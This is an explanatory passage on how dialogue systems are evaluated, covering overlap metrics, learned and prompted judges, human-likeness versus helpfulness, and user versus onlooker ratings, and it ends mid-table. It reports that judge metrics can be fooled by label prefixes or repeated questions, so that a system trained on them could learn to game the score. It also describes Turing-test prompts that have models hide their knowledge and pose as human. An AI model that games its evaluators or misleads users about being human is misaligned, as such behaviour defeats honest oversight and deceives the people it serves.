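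Even with these corrections, perplexity does not test whether a reply is true. Suppose the model that assigned a probability of 0.05 to "N12" had assigned 0.10 to "N21", a bus that goes to a different town. "Take bus N21 home" would then have a perplexity of 5.9, better than the correct reply's 7.1. A model's probabilities reflect what people tend to write, and people may often write about the wrong bus. The traveller's needs affect perplexity only through the words people used in the test conversations.

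### Comparing a reply with a human one

Perplexity is calculated from a model's probabilities, which some dialogue systems don't produce because they retrieve ready-made replies. Developers have often used word overlap instead, which requires only the system's reply and a reference reply that a person gave in the same context. The score rises with the number of words the two share.

BLEU, the best-known metric of this kind, was designed for machine translation. It counts how many of the reply's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and often for sequences of three and four. For one reply, with words and pairs weighted equally, the score is

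BLEU-2 = brevity penalty × √(share of words that match × share of pairs that match)

The brevity penalty lowers the score of replies that are shorter than the reference. Otherwise a system could score well by saying only "the".

The traveller's replies show what can go wrong. Let the reference be Reply C: "The N12 night bus will get you home. It leaves from outside the station at 00:40." Reply D is identical except that it gives the time as 01:10. D matches the reference on 15 of its 16 words and 14 of its 15 pairs, so

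BLEU-2 of D = 1 × √(15/16 × 14/15) ≈ 0.94

This is close to the maximum of 1, although the traveller who follows D will miss the bus. Another system might reply, "Taxis wait by platform one." That could get the traveller home, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

Other metrics use a looser definition of a match. METEOR also counts synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of the same word. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Embedding metrics represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts, and compare the lists. An embedding metric might give the taxi reply some credit for being about transport, but it would still score D higher.

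### Word overlap and human ratings

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested these metrics on casual Twitter exchanges and on requests for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. For each type of conversation, they took 20 contexts with five replies apiece: three from dialogue systems, one written by a person, and one random line from elsewhere. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed little with the others'.

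The table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 if the metric and the volunteers put the replies in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

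The last row shows that the poor results were not due to people disagreeing about which replies were good. On Twitter, the best metric correlated only weakly with the ratings. The metrics did worst on Ubuntu, where people wanted help with a problem and helpfulness therefore mattered most. No metric had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings there. Liu and colleagues suggest that correct answers to Ubuntu questions contain technical words that the systems rarely produced, and that the range of possible answers may also be wider.

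Even the 0.36 correlation may overstate how well BLEU-2 tracks human judgment. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the", which add little to the meaning, BLEU-2's correlation on Twitter fell to 0.20. BLEU-4 is also less informative than its correlation suggests. Almost no reply shared a four-word sequence with its reference, so BLEU-4 scores were nearly always close to zero. The correlation came from a small adjustment that gives some credit for shorter matches, which made BLEU-4 a noisier version of BLEU-2.

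Replies that differed in length from the reference by six or more words also scored lower on single-word matching, averaging 0.10, compared with 0.17 for replies closer in length. The volunteers rated both groups almost the same, at 2.57 and 2.66.

The experiment had only 100 replies of each kind, so a measured correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.5. Each context also had only one reference. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier metric that compared a reply with several references, which people had rated for quality. That metric had a weak to moderate correlation with judgements of Twitter conversations. They also expect BLEU to work better when a system only has to put a fixed message into words, since there are fewer good ways to do that.

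A metric can also give precise scores that don't track people's judgments. On the Ubuntu conversations, the average of word embeddings gave one system 0.58 and another 0.13, each with a margin of error of only 0.003. The same metric had no significant correlation with people's ratings of Ubuntu replies, so this large gap was poor evidence that the first system was better. Testing more responses would make the averages more precise but wouldn't change what the metric measures.

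### Metrics that learn to judge

Later metrics use a second model to score the reply based on the context, without a reference. Some developers train a model for this purpose, while others prompt a general language model to grade the reply.

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, compared both kinds on two sets of conversations that people had already rated. DailyDialog consists of everyday conversations whose replies average about eight tokens. In Topical-Chat, speakers discuss facts they have been given, and replies average about 23 tokens.

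They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of replies and asks whether the metric and the people put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.56 means that the two rankings agree on 78% of pairs, since 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

How well a trained metric works depends heavily on what it was trained to predict. DialogRPT was trained on Reddit to predict things like how many upvotes and replies a comment would get. Its overall score correlated only weakly with people's judgements, with a tau of 0.02 on DailyDialog and 0.18 on Topical-Chat. Popularity on Reddit is evidently a poor guide to whether a reply suits an ordinary conversation.

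UniEval did much better, with 0.35 on DailyDialog and 0.49 on Topical-Chat. Its developers trained it to answer yes/no questions about several qualities of a reply, using artificial examples made from Topical-Chat conversations. Vasselli and colleagues checked that none of their test conversations were in the training data. But UniEval may have had an advantage on Topical-Chat because it was trained on the same type of conversation.

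Prompted models needed no special training, and the best of them agreed with people more often. Vasselli and colleagues asked each model to score several qualities from 1 to 5, then averaged those scores with the model's overall score. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, reached a tau of 0.56 on DailyDialog and 0.62 on Topical-Chat. Without ties, those figures would mean that it ordered roughly four in five pairs as people did.

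### Deliberately bad responses

A metric can agree with people on ordinary replies and still give high scores to absurd ones. Vasselli and colleagues therefore made 20 bad or altered versions of a reply for each conversation. In one, a person asks, "What did you want to drink?" and the original reply is that the speaker was thinking about getting a soda. The researchers altered such replies in four ways:

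- **Labels.** They put "teacher:", "agent:" or "user:" in front of the original reply.
- **Stock replies.** They replaced it with a fixed phrase, such as "I don't know, what do you think?"
- **Broken grammar.** They scrambled, removed or repeated words.
- **Repetition.** They copied the question, either as the whole reply or in front of the original one.

A metric was fooled if it did not score the original reply above the altered one. The table gives the average over the four kinds of change. "Weighted" is a second way of reading a language model's score.

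| Metric | Agreement with people, DailyDialog | Agreement with people, Topical-Chat | Fooled, DailyDialog | Fooled, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.35 | 0.49 | 23% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 17% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.49 | 0.47 | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.62 | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.53 | 0.59 | 3% | 1% |

The ordinary version takes the whole number that the model writes. The weighted version also uses the probabilities of the other numbers:

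score = (1 × probability of 1) + (2 × probability of 2) + … + (5 × probability of 5)

Suppose a model gives one reply a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another reply a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. If it outputs only the most likely score, both replies get a 4. If the scores are instead averaged, weighted by their probabilities, the replies get 4.4 and 4.1, so the first ranks higher.

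Breaking ties like this reduced how often labels misled GPT-4o on DailyDialog from 27% to 3%, while its agreement with people fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53. A developer who looked only at agreement would have chosen the version that labels misled more often. But on Topical-Chat, the weighted version agreed much less with people's ratings of whether each reply used the given fact, with agreement falling from 0.53 to 0.13.

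UniEval's one serious weakness was that it scored 76% of the repetitions on DailyDialog too highly, probably because it rewarded similarity between the reply and the context. A system trained to maximise UniEval's score could learn to repeat the user's question, just as a system trained on word overlap could learn to imitate the wording of its references. DialogRPT had already had a similar problem in a 2023 contest on writing teachers' replies, where adding "teacher:" to the front of a reply raised its score.

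Some of the altered replies were hardly worse than the originals, so the rates overstate the problem. Prompted models gave the same score to replies with and without punctuation in 21–39% of cases, and many people would do the same. Adding "user:" to a good reply is odd but leaves the advice intact. Repeating the question instead of answering it is a more serious failure, and the weighted version of GPT-4o missed only 5% of repetitions on DailyDialog.

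The test also left out the most important kind of bad reply for someone who wants help, which is a fluent answer with a wrong fact. All four kinds of change alter the form of a reply or make it less suited to the conversation, whereas in Reply D only the time is wrong. A metric could pass the whole test and still give a high score to a reply that recommends a bus that has already left.

### Scoring whole conversations in the 2025 challenge

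Judging whole conversations is harder, at least for small models. In 2025, teams in one track of the Dialog System Technology Challenge, a recurring research competition, had to predict people's ratings of conversations between a person and a machine, using only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The ten criteria included relevance, empathy, trust and overall quality, but not helpfulness.

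*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* describes one team's entry in a competition to score dialogue automatically on ten criteria. The team tried prompting language models, training its own models on earlier ratings, and combining the two. Prompting came second, although its scores correlated only modestly with people's ratings. The organisers' baseline came first. It used a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that its developers had trained to detect unsafe content, and the organisers simply prompted it to rate all ten criteria at once.

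The team's trained models did well on some criteria in its own checks but worse on the final test. This looks like overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. The organisers had supplied only 185 rated conversations, and the team kept half of them for checking. It added 244 from older collections, but these were rated on different criteria, so the team had to use ratings for "likeable" as ratings for empathy and those for "error recovery" as ratings for skill. The machine's turns also differed in length, averaging 12 to 19 words in the older collections, 130 in the challenge's training data and 193 in its final test.

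The ratings were also a weak standard. Only one person rated each of the 185 conversations, and some raters were online workers while others were laboratory staff. Many criteria were rated from 0 to 100 in the training data but from 1 to 10 in the final test. No metric can correlate highly with partly arbitrary ratings, so the ratings probably caused part of the gap between the models and people.

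The results are even harder to interpret because the competition ranked teams by their average absolute correlation, which ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative. A metric that rated the worst conversations highest and the best lowest would score as well as one that put them in the right order. The team therefore checked its positive correlations separately when choosing its prompts.

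The models in both 2025 studies are now old or small, so a current model would probably agree with raters more often. It is hard to say how much more, because raters' mistakes limit how often an accurate model can agree with them. If a model judge looked up the bus time and correctly marked Reply D as wrong, it would agree less with crowd workers who hadn't checked.

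## Whether sounding human makes a response more helpful

Human-likeness is easier to judge than helpfulness, so evaluators could use it as a proxy if human-sounding responses were generally more helpful. Whether they are depends on what "human-likeness" means, and researchers use the term for at least three different qualities.

| Quality | How researchers measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person | Judges guess whether a person or a machine is replying | "no idea sorry, ask the staff" |
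| Human tone | A program or a rater scores the wording | "Oh no, you poor thing! I'd be so happy to help!" |
| Social understanding | Users mark replies that connect with them or grasp their situation | "You must be tired. The N12 leaves from outside at 00:40, and the waiting room is open until then." |

Only the last example gets the traveller home, and it does so mainly by naming the bus.

### Passing for a person

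Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's imitation game with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. An interrogator messaged a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. If interrogators could not tell a system from a person, they would pick it as the person in about half of its games.

| System | Judged human, with a persona | Judged human, without a persona |
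|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | Not tested | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |

Language models without a persona received a prompt containing the rules of the game, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The persona prompt added a character, a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who likes video games, and instructions to use some slang, never end a sentence with a full stop and keep most replies under five words.

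The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making it more knowledgeable. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can add knowledge only by stating facts. The prompt without a persona already included the news and the rules, and the persona mostly described how to write. It also told the model that it did not have "expansive world knowledge" and shouldn't pretend to.

Hiding knowledge made sense in this game. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and they most often based their verdicts on writing style. When they judged someone human for not knowing something, they were right more often than when they gave most other reasons. Turing expected a machine to get sums wrong on purpose, and the persona prompt applies the same idea to general knowledge.

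The two systems at the bottom of the table show that passing for a person has little to do with being useful. ELIZA, a program from 1966, was judged human about as often as GPT-4o, which could write a cover letter or explain a tax form. Some interrogators thought ELIZA was human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

Jones and Bergen did not measure helpfulness, so their experiment cannot show that the persona made GPT-4.5 less helpful. But the persona's instructions would make many tasks harder. A model that answers in fewer than five words and avoids showing what it knows could not explain which bus to take, where it stops and what to do if it is full.

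The conflict between sounding human and being helpful is explicit in the prompt for an imitation game that Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran in Finnish and report in *Cultural Competence in Context*. A language model wrote the prompt at their request. Its stated aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful", but to be credible as an ordinary person. The model playing the game was allowed to forget details and give evasive answers, and was told to avoid lists and understanding everything too quickly. ChatGPT 5.2 then played against people. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided.

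With so few games, the judges' true accuracy might have been somewhat better than chance, up to about 64%. In 23 rounds, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and they were right in only two. They underestimated how well the model could imitate casual writing, but that error is not evidence about the quality of its answers.

Imitating a particular person is harder. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from ten years of one author's messages and tested on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. In ten rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the judges chose the system seven times. In another 20 rounds, it competed with the real author, whom the judges chose 13 times. Neither result differs reliably from chance. In each round, the players discussed a problem, such as how to get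 a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The judges had to say who was the author, and nobody scored whether the proposed solutions would work.

### Scoring a human tone

A response can sound human even when the user knows that a machine wrote it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measure this tone by asking which is more likely to come before the response, "he said" or "she said" on the one hand, or "it said" on the other. They use GPT-2 to calculate the probabilities:

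tone score = ln [(probability of "He said" + response, plus probability of "She said" + response) ÷ probability of "It said" + response]

If the three probabilities are 60, 48 and 100 in some very small unit, the score is ln (108 ÷ 100), or about 0.08. "Hello!" gets a positive score because people say it more often than things do, while computer code gets a negative one. The score uses only the first 300 characters, so it is sensitive to how a response opens. Four students labelled a sample of texts as human-like or not, and the texts they called human-like had higher scores on average.

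Cheng and colleagues applied the score to five datasets of preferences between responses to the same prompt. People made the choices in four of them, and the fifth used ratings by GPT-4. In all five, the chosen responses had a less human tone on average than the rejected ones. One reason may be that pleasantries such as "Happy to help!" delay the answer. A phrase such as "I can imagine that feeling" can also be misleading when a machine produces it.

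Greetings were an exception. People who wrote "hello" tended to choose the more human reply, by about 3%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The direction makes sense, because someone who says hello usually wants a greeting back.

### Small differences between unequal models

The preference for a less human tone is small. The largest gap was in PRISM, a collection of conversations, many about values and politics, with people from 75 countries. The average tone score was about 0.04 for chosen responses and 0.08 for rejected ones. These scores are logarithms of ratios, and the ratios themselves are 1.04 and 1.08, a difference of about 4%. With hundreds of thousands of responses, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

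Tone may not be the cause of the difference either, because the two responses often came from models of different strength. In one published example, a user asks for a configuration file that installs a server. A small Llama 2 model first greets the user and describes itself as a responsible and honest assistant, while GPT-3.5 starts on the file. The choice may have depended on which file was better. In another example, a user asks a model how old it is. The model claims to be 30 in the rejected response and explains that it is an AI in the chosen one, which may have been preferred because it was true.

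An invented case shows how far this could distort the averages. Suppose a strong model has an average tone score of 0.01 and a weak model 0.11. People choose the strong model's response 70% of the time because its content is better, and they pay no attention to tone. The averages are then

chosen responses: (0.7 × 0.01) + (0.3 × 0.11) = 0.04

rejected responses: (0.3 × 0.01) + (0.7 × 0.11) = 0.08

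These are the PRISM figures, produced by people who don't care about tone at all, though the real preferences may have arisen differently. In Anthropic's collection, one of the five, workers compared two responses from the company's own assistant, so differences in strength should matter less there, but a fair test of tone needs responses that are otherwise equally good.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to such a test by training a version of Llama 3 to sound less human, using 500 pairs of responses in which the preferred one had the less human tone. They then compared the new version with the original on 500 prompts where the two responses clearly differed in tone, and three people judged each pair. The majority preferred the less human version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%. This difference is not statistically significant. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from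 about 4 percentage points in favor of the original to about 12 in favor of the less human version.

Even a clear win for the less human version over the original would have been hard to interpret, because the training pairs also taught the model to imitate better answers. A third version, trained on preferences without regard to tone, also sounded less human than the original. The judges compared the less human version only with the original, though comparing it with the third version would have isolated the effect of tone better.

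The result suggests that developers can remove some human tone without making users much less satisfied. The judges' comments show that an average near zero can come from strong but opposing opinions. Some liked the original for being friendly and engaging, while others found the new version "more to the point". One disliked an AI implying that it was sorry when it could not feel anything.

### What people mean when they ask for more

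In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 76% said they would prefer a more human-like system.

These users may not have been asking for a chattier tone, so the apparent conflict with the preference data may not be real. When they explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. An assistant that follows the conversation better would be more human-like in their sense, and probably more helpful, even without a chattier tone.

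In a second experiment, the researchers varied the chatbot's manner for 2,400 people in six of the countries. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis and informal language, varied its response speed, showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. Users rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the plainest version. They also wrote more to it, but they did not rate it as more competent or intelligent, or entrust it with more points in a game with real rewards.

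Perceived competence did not change, and it is closer to what someone with a task needs than the extra writing is. Reactions may depend on the country. Brazilian participants were keener to use a human-like version again, while Japanese participants were less keen when the chatbot had the human-like design without the extra warmth. These results are tentative because each version had only about 100 users per country.

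### A friendly guide to the embassy

*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a friendlier manner helped people finish a task. Participants imagined they had arrived in a foreign capital without their phone or documents and had to find their embassy on a map. A chatbot gave directions in a friendly style to 155 people and in a direct style to 157. Both versions followed the same route and were told to hold back certain details until asked, such as that the right church was the tallest one.

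| | Friendly | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Found the embassy | 76% | 62% |
| Satisfaction with the conversation, from 19 to 133 | 102 | 96 |

The friendly style improved measured usefulness by 14 percentage points, but users did not rate it significantly higher for helpfulness or for how natural and human-like the conversation felt. The improvement apparently did not come from the chatbot seeming more like a person.

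Besides changing the wording, the friendly version also encouraged users, offered local tips and repeated the directions when someone seemed confused. Repeating directions is practical help that a chatbot could give in any tone. Encouragement may also have made people more willing to ask about the church, although users of the two versions sent about the same number of messages.

Another 158 people got the directions as written steps, with no chatbot, and they found the embassy more often than either group. The least human-like format was therefore the most helpful on this task. Derner and colleagues suggest that phrasing questions and reading replies took effort that the steps did not require. They caution that the whole map was visible, so the result may not apply to finding one's way in a real city.

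Results also vary between tasks. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a review of experiments on how chatbots should communicate, found that in most of them the better style depended on the request, the situation or what the user already knew. In one experiment, people found a formal chatbot more appropriate only when it asked for their medical history. In another, adding small talk and encouragement to a shopping assistant for older adults had no overall effect.

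### Social understanding

Social understanding is more plausibly part of helpfulness, because a system that misreads a person's situation will often give the wrong help. Lee and colleagues tested social understanding in an experiment on social dialogue, alongside studies of question answering and other tasks. They gave 189 crowd workers everyday social situations to discuss with one of four language models. Each conversation lasted more than ten turns or 250 words, and the worker then marked individual responses.

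The most informative comparison is between two versions of GPT-3: Davinci, the original model, and TextDavinci, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

| What workers judged | TextDavinci | Davinci |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded human | 93% | 92% |
| Showed "humanness" | 37% | 24% |
| Made sense | 94% | 89% |
| Was specific to what the user said | 83% | 92% |
| Did not put the user off talking again | 91% | 91% |

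When judging "humanness", some workers marked responses they felt an emotional connection to, and others marked responses that showed an understanding of social situations. The first two rows therefore separate human tone from social understanding. Nearly every response sounded human, but only a quarter to a third showed the social understanding Lee and colleagues were looking for.

TextDavinci scored 13 percentage points higher than Davinci on humanness, yet workers were equally inclined to continue with either model. Lee and colleagues suggest that Davinci made up for this by being more specific. When they told TextDavinci "I have a cat", all five of its sampled replies asked for the cat's name. Davinci's replies were more varied and included "What kind of cat?", but also "This sentence is false."

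The experiment doesn't show that social understanding is unimportant. Workers marked only the responses that made them not want to talk again, and 91% of responses passed for both models, which left little room for a difference. After the conversation, workers also rated their willingness to talk to the chatbot again, at 4.09 out of 5 for TextDavinci and 3.80 for Davinci. Neither this gap nor the one in humanness is marked as statistically significant. The workers did not rate helpfulness because the conversations had no task.

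### When the user wants company or comfort

The reply "Oh no, that's awful. I'd be furious" did not help the stranded traveller, but it could help someone who has got home and wants to complain about the journey. This user wants to feel understood, so sounding human can be part of the help.

Experiments on loneliness support the idea that sounding human makes a response more helpful. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than talking to a task-based assistant, writing a journal or watching YouTube. It worked about as well as talking to a human stranger, largely because people felt heard. A separate experiment found that daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion, but the human texting partners had first met face to face, which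 may have given them an advantage.

The effect of a supportive reply depends on more than its words. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, summarise earlier studies in which judges who didn't know the source often rated AI replies as more empathic than people's. When the recipients of such replies learned that an AI had written them, most felt less heard. They evidently valued the replies partly because someone had taken the trouble to listen, and a system can't provide that by sounding more human unless it hides what it is.

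The choice of listener may also matter, as the main finding of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests. In two of that paper's experiments, the AI wrote about 57 words per turn and the human listeners about 15, so comparing them involves much more than tone.

A friendlier character does not necessarily seem more helpful, even for emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), ordinary people rated a model's replies in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. Average helpfulness was 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 respectively, although the friend and therapist characters differed substantially in how often they endorsed what the user said or offered another perspective. The similar ratings could mean that these differences don't matter, or that the raters did not see why they might.

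Ratings may also miss a benefit that takes weeks to appear. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three exercise-coaching chatbots that differed only in how much empathy they showed. Thirteen people used them over six weeks. They had trouble telling the versions apart, and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and more helpful (the study's word is "useful"). Yet their step counts rose more with the more empathetic versions. This suggests that empathy can help people who don't notice it, but with 13 participants, the result only justifies running a bigger trial.

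The same human manner that comforts someone in one conversation could also leave them lonelier over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. This does not prove that the companions were responsible, since people with fewer friends may be more likely to use them.

### When the user wants a realistic partner

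Human-likeness matters most when someone wants to practise talking to people. A trainee counsellor who talks to a simulated client needs the client to behave like a real one, so the system's task is to resemble a person.

Kumar and colleagues had 968 people comfort simulated partners with troubles such as a lost job or a relative's cancer. Afterwards, 91% of participants said that these troubles were quite or very realistic. But among those who held three practice conversations without feedback, only 2.9% became reliably better at expressing empathy, and 1.6% became worse. When an AI coach also commented on their replies, 21.6% improved. Most of the benefit came from the coach, which did not play a person in trouble. However, every group practised with a realistic partner, so the experiment can't show whether a less realistic one would have worked as well.

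Some kinds of practice also require a partner with human faults. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) describes a tool that lets researchers rehearse interviews with simulated people. Its users found the answers plausible but unusually articulate, cooperative and complete. Real interviewees can be brief or guarded, and an interviewer has to learn to draw them out. One user, who studies people who are deaf or hard of hearing, noted that the AI's language was too advanced to give any practice in rephrasing questions. Clear, complete answers would help most people who consult an assistant, but they made this tool less helpful because its users wanted to practise with difficult interviewees.

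## Who can judge whether a response helped

Users of the interview rehearsal tool wanted practice with difficult people. An onlooker who read the transcripts without knowing this might have praised the tool's clear, complete answers. The users were better able to judge whether those answers helped, because they knew what they wanted.

The drawback of asking users is that most never rate a response, and those who do may judge by personal standards, such as a dislike of long answers. Outside raters, such as those in TuringAdvice and LaMDA, are cheap to hire, and researchers can train them to apply one standard. The choice between users and outside raters depends largely on how well the raters can guess what users thought.

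### How much onlookers need to see

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how much of a conversation onlookers need to read to judge a response. They took one response from each of 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Three crowd workers rated each response for relevance. In a separate task, three rated it for helpfulness ("usefulness" in the paper).

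Workers judged relevance by whether a recommended film matched the user's request, without seeing the user's next turn. They rated helpfulness on three levels, and for this they could see the next turn. The researchers showed them this turn because a film of the right genre doesn't help a user who dislikes its main actor.

The researchers varied how much of the earlier conversation workers saw. The table gives agreement between workers as kappa.

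| Earlier conversation shown | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three utterances | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven utterances | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Workers who saw no earlier conversation rated more responses as relevant and more as helpful. Siro and colleagues suggest that people rate a system favorably when they lack the evidence to fault it. A study that shows raters only the latest exchange may therefore overestimate the system's quality.

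More context improved agreement on relevance, probably because these users tended to state their preferences early. Agreement on helpfulness fell when workers saw seven utterances, apparently because the evidence sometimes conflicted. For example, a user might say early on that they had seen a film but, when the system recommended it again, say they would watch it. Workers who saw only the last three utterances would miss the conflict, so their higher agreement may reflect missing evidence rather than better judgement.

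Context also changed the verdicts themselves. The verdicts workers reached with no context matched those reached with seven utterances of context for 61% of responses on relevance, but only 15% on helpfulness. Choosing at random among three equally likely levels would produce a match about a third of the time, so the extra context must have shifted the helpfulness ratings systematically.

The researchers then tried replacing the earlier conversation with something shorter.

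| Shown instead of the earlier conversation | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| The user's first request, copied word for word | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| A statement by GPT-4 of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

GPT-4's summaries slightly improved agreement on relevance but not on helpfulness, and its statements of the user's goal lowered agreement on helpfulness. Some workers said the summaries did not convey the user's emotions. Copying one sentence from the user worked best, though it might work less well when users change their minds, which they seldom did in these conversations.

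The choice of substitute also affected the workers' judgments. They judged 60% of responses unhelpful when they saw the first request, compared with 45% when they saw a summary. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users, so they could not tell which figure was more accurate.

### Scoring a response before and after the reply

In 2019, Eskenazi and colleagues tested how much seeing the user's next turn changes a rater's opinion of a response. Each rater read the conversation up to the response and scored the user's likely satisfaction from 1 to 5. The rater then saw the user's reply and scored the same response again.

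In one example, a person asks how hard a climb is and is told that it is very difficult, with few places to put hands and feet. This answers the question, so it scores 5. The person then asks, "What did you do last week?", and the response's score falls to 3 because they seem to have lost interest. In another example, a bus information system asks where a caller is leaving from, and the caller says "eight". The system responds with an example of how to phrase a request, which seems unhelpful and scores 2. But the caller then gives a street name, as the system needed, and the response's score rises to 5.

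The four researchers scored 30 responses from each of four collections.

| Collection | Agreement before seeing the reply (kappa) | Agreement after seeing it (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Bus enquiries | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Restaurant searches | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Everyday conversations | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Telephone conversations between people | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The two scores were the same in 46% of cases. The first was higher in 35% and lower in 19%, so raters who had not seen the reply were too generous about twice as often as too harsh.

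The raters had designed the scheme themselves, which may have influenced their scores. The second score is still a guess, because someone who changes the subject after hearing about a climb may be bored or may have learned all they wanted to know. A reply can also make an unhelpful response look helpful, as when the paid tester who had asked for Eritrean food agreed to any kind of food.

Eskenazi and colleagues also trained simple models to predict the second score, using 1,250 responses from the bus system. The models were right 55% of the time when given the previous turn and the response, 60% when given only the user's reply, and 66% when given the response and the reply. The reply was therefore the best single piece of evidence, but it is not yet available when a system is choosing what to say.

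### Comparing onlookers with users

Only users' own ratings can show whether third parties correctly judge if a response helped. Search engine researchers have long used third parties to judge results, a practice known as the Cranfield paradigm. In *Evaluating the Cranfield Paradigm for Conversational Search Systems*, Fu, Yilmaz and Lipani (2022) tested whether this practice works for conversational search. They found only weak agreement between users' and crowd workers' satisfaction ratings, although the two sets of ratings showed similar patterns.

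Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) give that account in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. They also ran their own study in China. Over 45 days, 51 people brought questions they wanted answered, and another 25 acted as the search system and looked up the answers. The users rated each response and each whole conversation from 0 to 4. Nine trained onlookers, in groups of three, then read conversations and tried to rate them as the user would.

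| Onlookers' ratings of the whole conversation | User gave the same rating | Same, counting "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" as one rating |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 62% | 91% |
| Two agreed | 48% | 68% |

Most of the mismatches were about how satisfied the user was, which matters little to a developer who only wants to find failures. But when the onlookers split two to one, the majority was often wrong. On the full scale, the user agreed with the onlooker in the minority 37% of the time and with none of the three 15% of the time.

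Chu and colleagues asked onlookers who had disagreed to reread the conversation, then showed them each other's ratings. Getting the onlookers to agree did not solve the problem.

| Stage | Agreement among onlookers (kappa) | Match with the user's rating |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | −0.13 | 33% |
| After rereading | 0.18 | 31% |
| After seeing the other ratings | 0.40 | 36% |

The starting figures are probably so low because they cover conversations the onlookers had disagreed about. The onlookers came to agree much more with each other but hardly any more with the user. Discussing their remaining disagreements raised the kappa between them to 0.96, which would look excellent in a study that reported only agreement between raters.

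Onlookers did better at ranking conversations than at matching users' exact ratings. When a user had rated two conversations differently, the onlookers' first ratings put them in the same order 71% to 77% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the onlookers' ratings. This comparison removes the effect of some users being stricter than others.

The researchers also predicted which of two conversations a user had preferred from ratings of the individual responses. Predictions based on the onlookers' ratings were right 65% of the time, and those based on the user's own ratings 86%. Both combined the ratings in the same way, so the onlookers were missing something about how each response had struck the user.

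Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations where the two sides' ratings differed by at least two points. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied. Eight of these users thought the responses were too short to be useful, three thought they were too long, two complained of slow replies, and one disliked the tone. Another eight gave no reason. An onlooker who reads a finished transcript doesn't have to wait for a slow reply or search a long one for an answer they need.

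### What ordinary use reveals

Developers can also learn from what users do without being asked. Eskenazi and colleagues recommend thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response, because they record an opinion immediately instead of relying on memory. They also suggest checking whether users come back, since paid testers have little reason to return.

Most people ignore the buttons. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant for signs of dissatisfaction.

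| Sign of dissatisfaction | Number found |
|---|---|
| Repeating a request | 10,337 |
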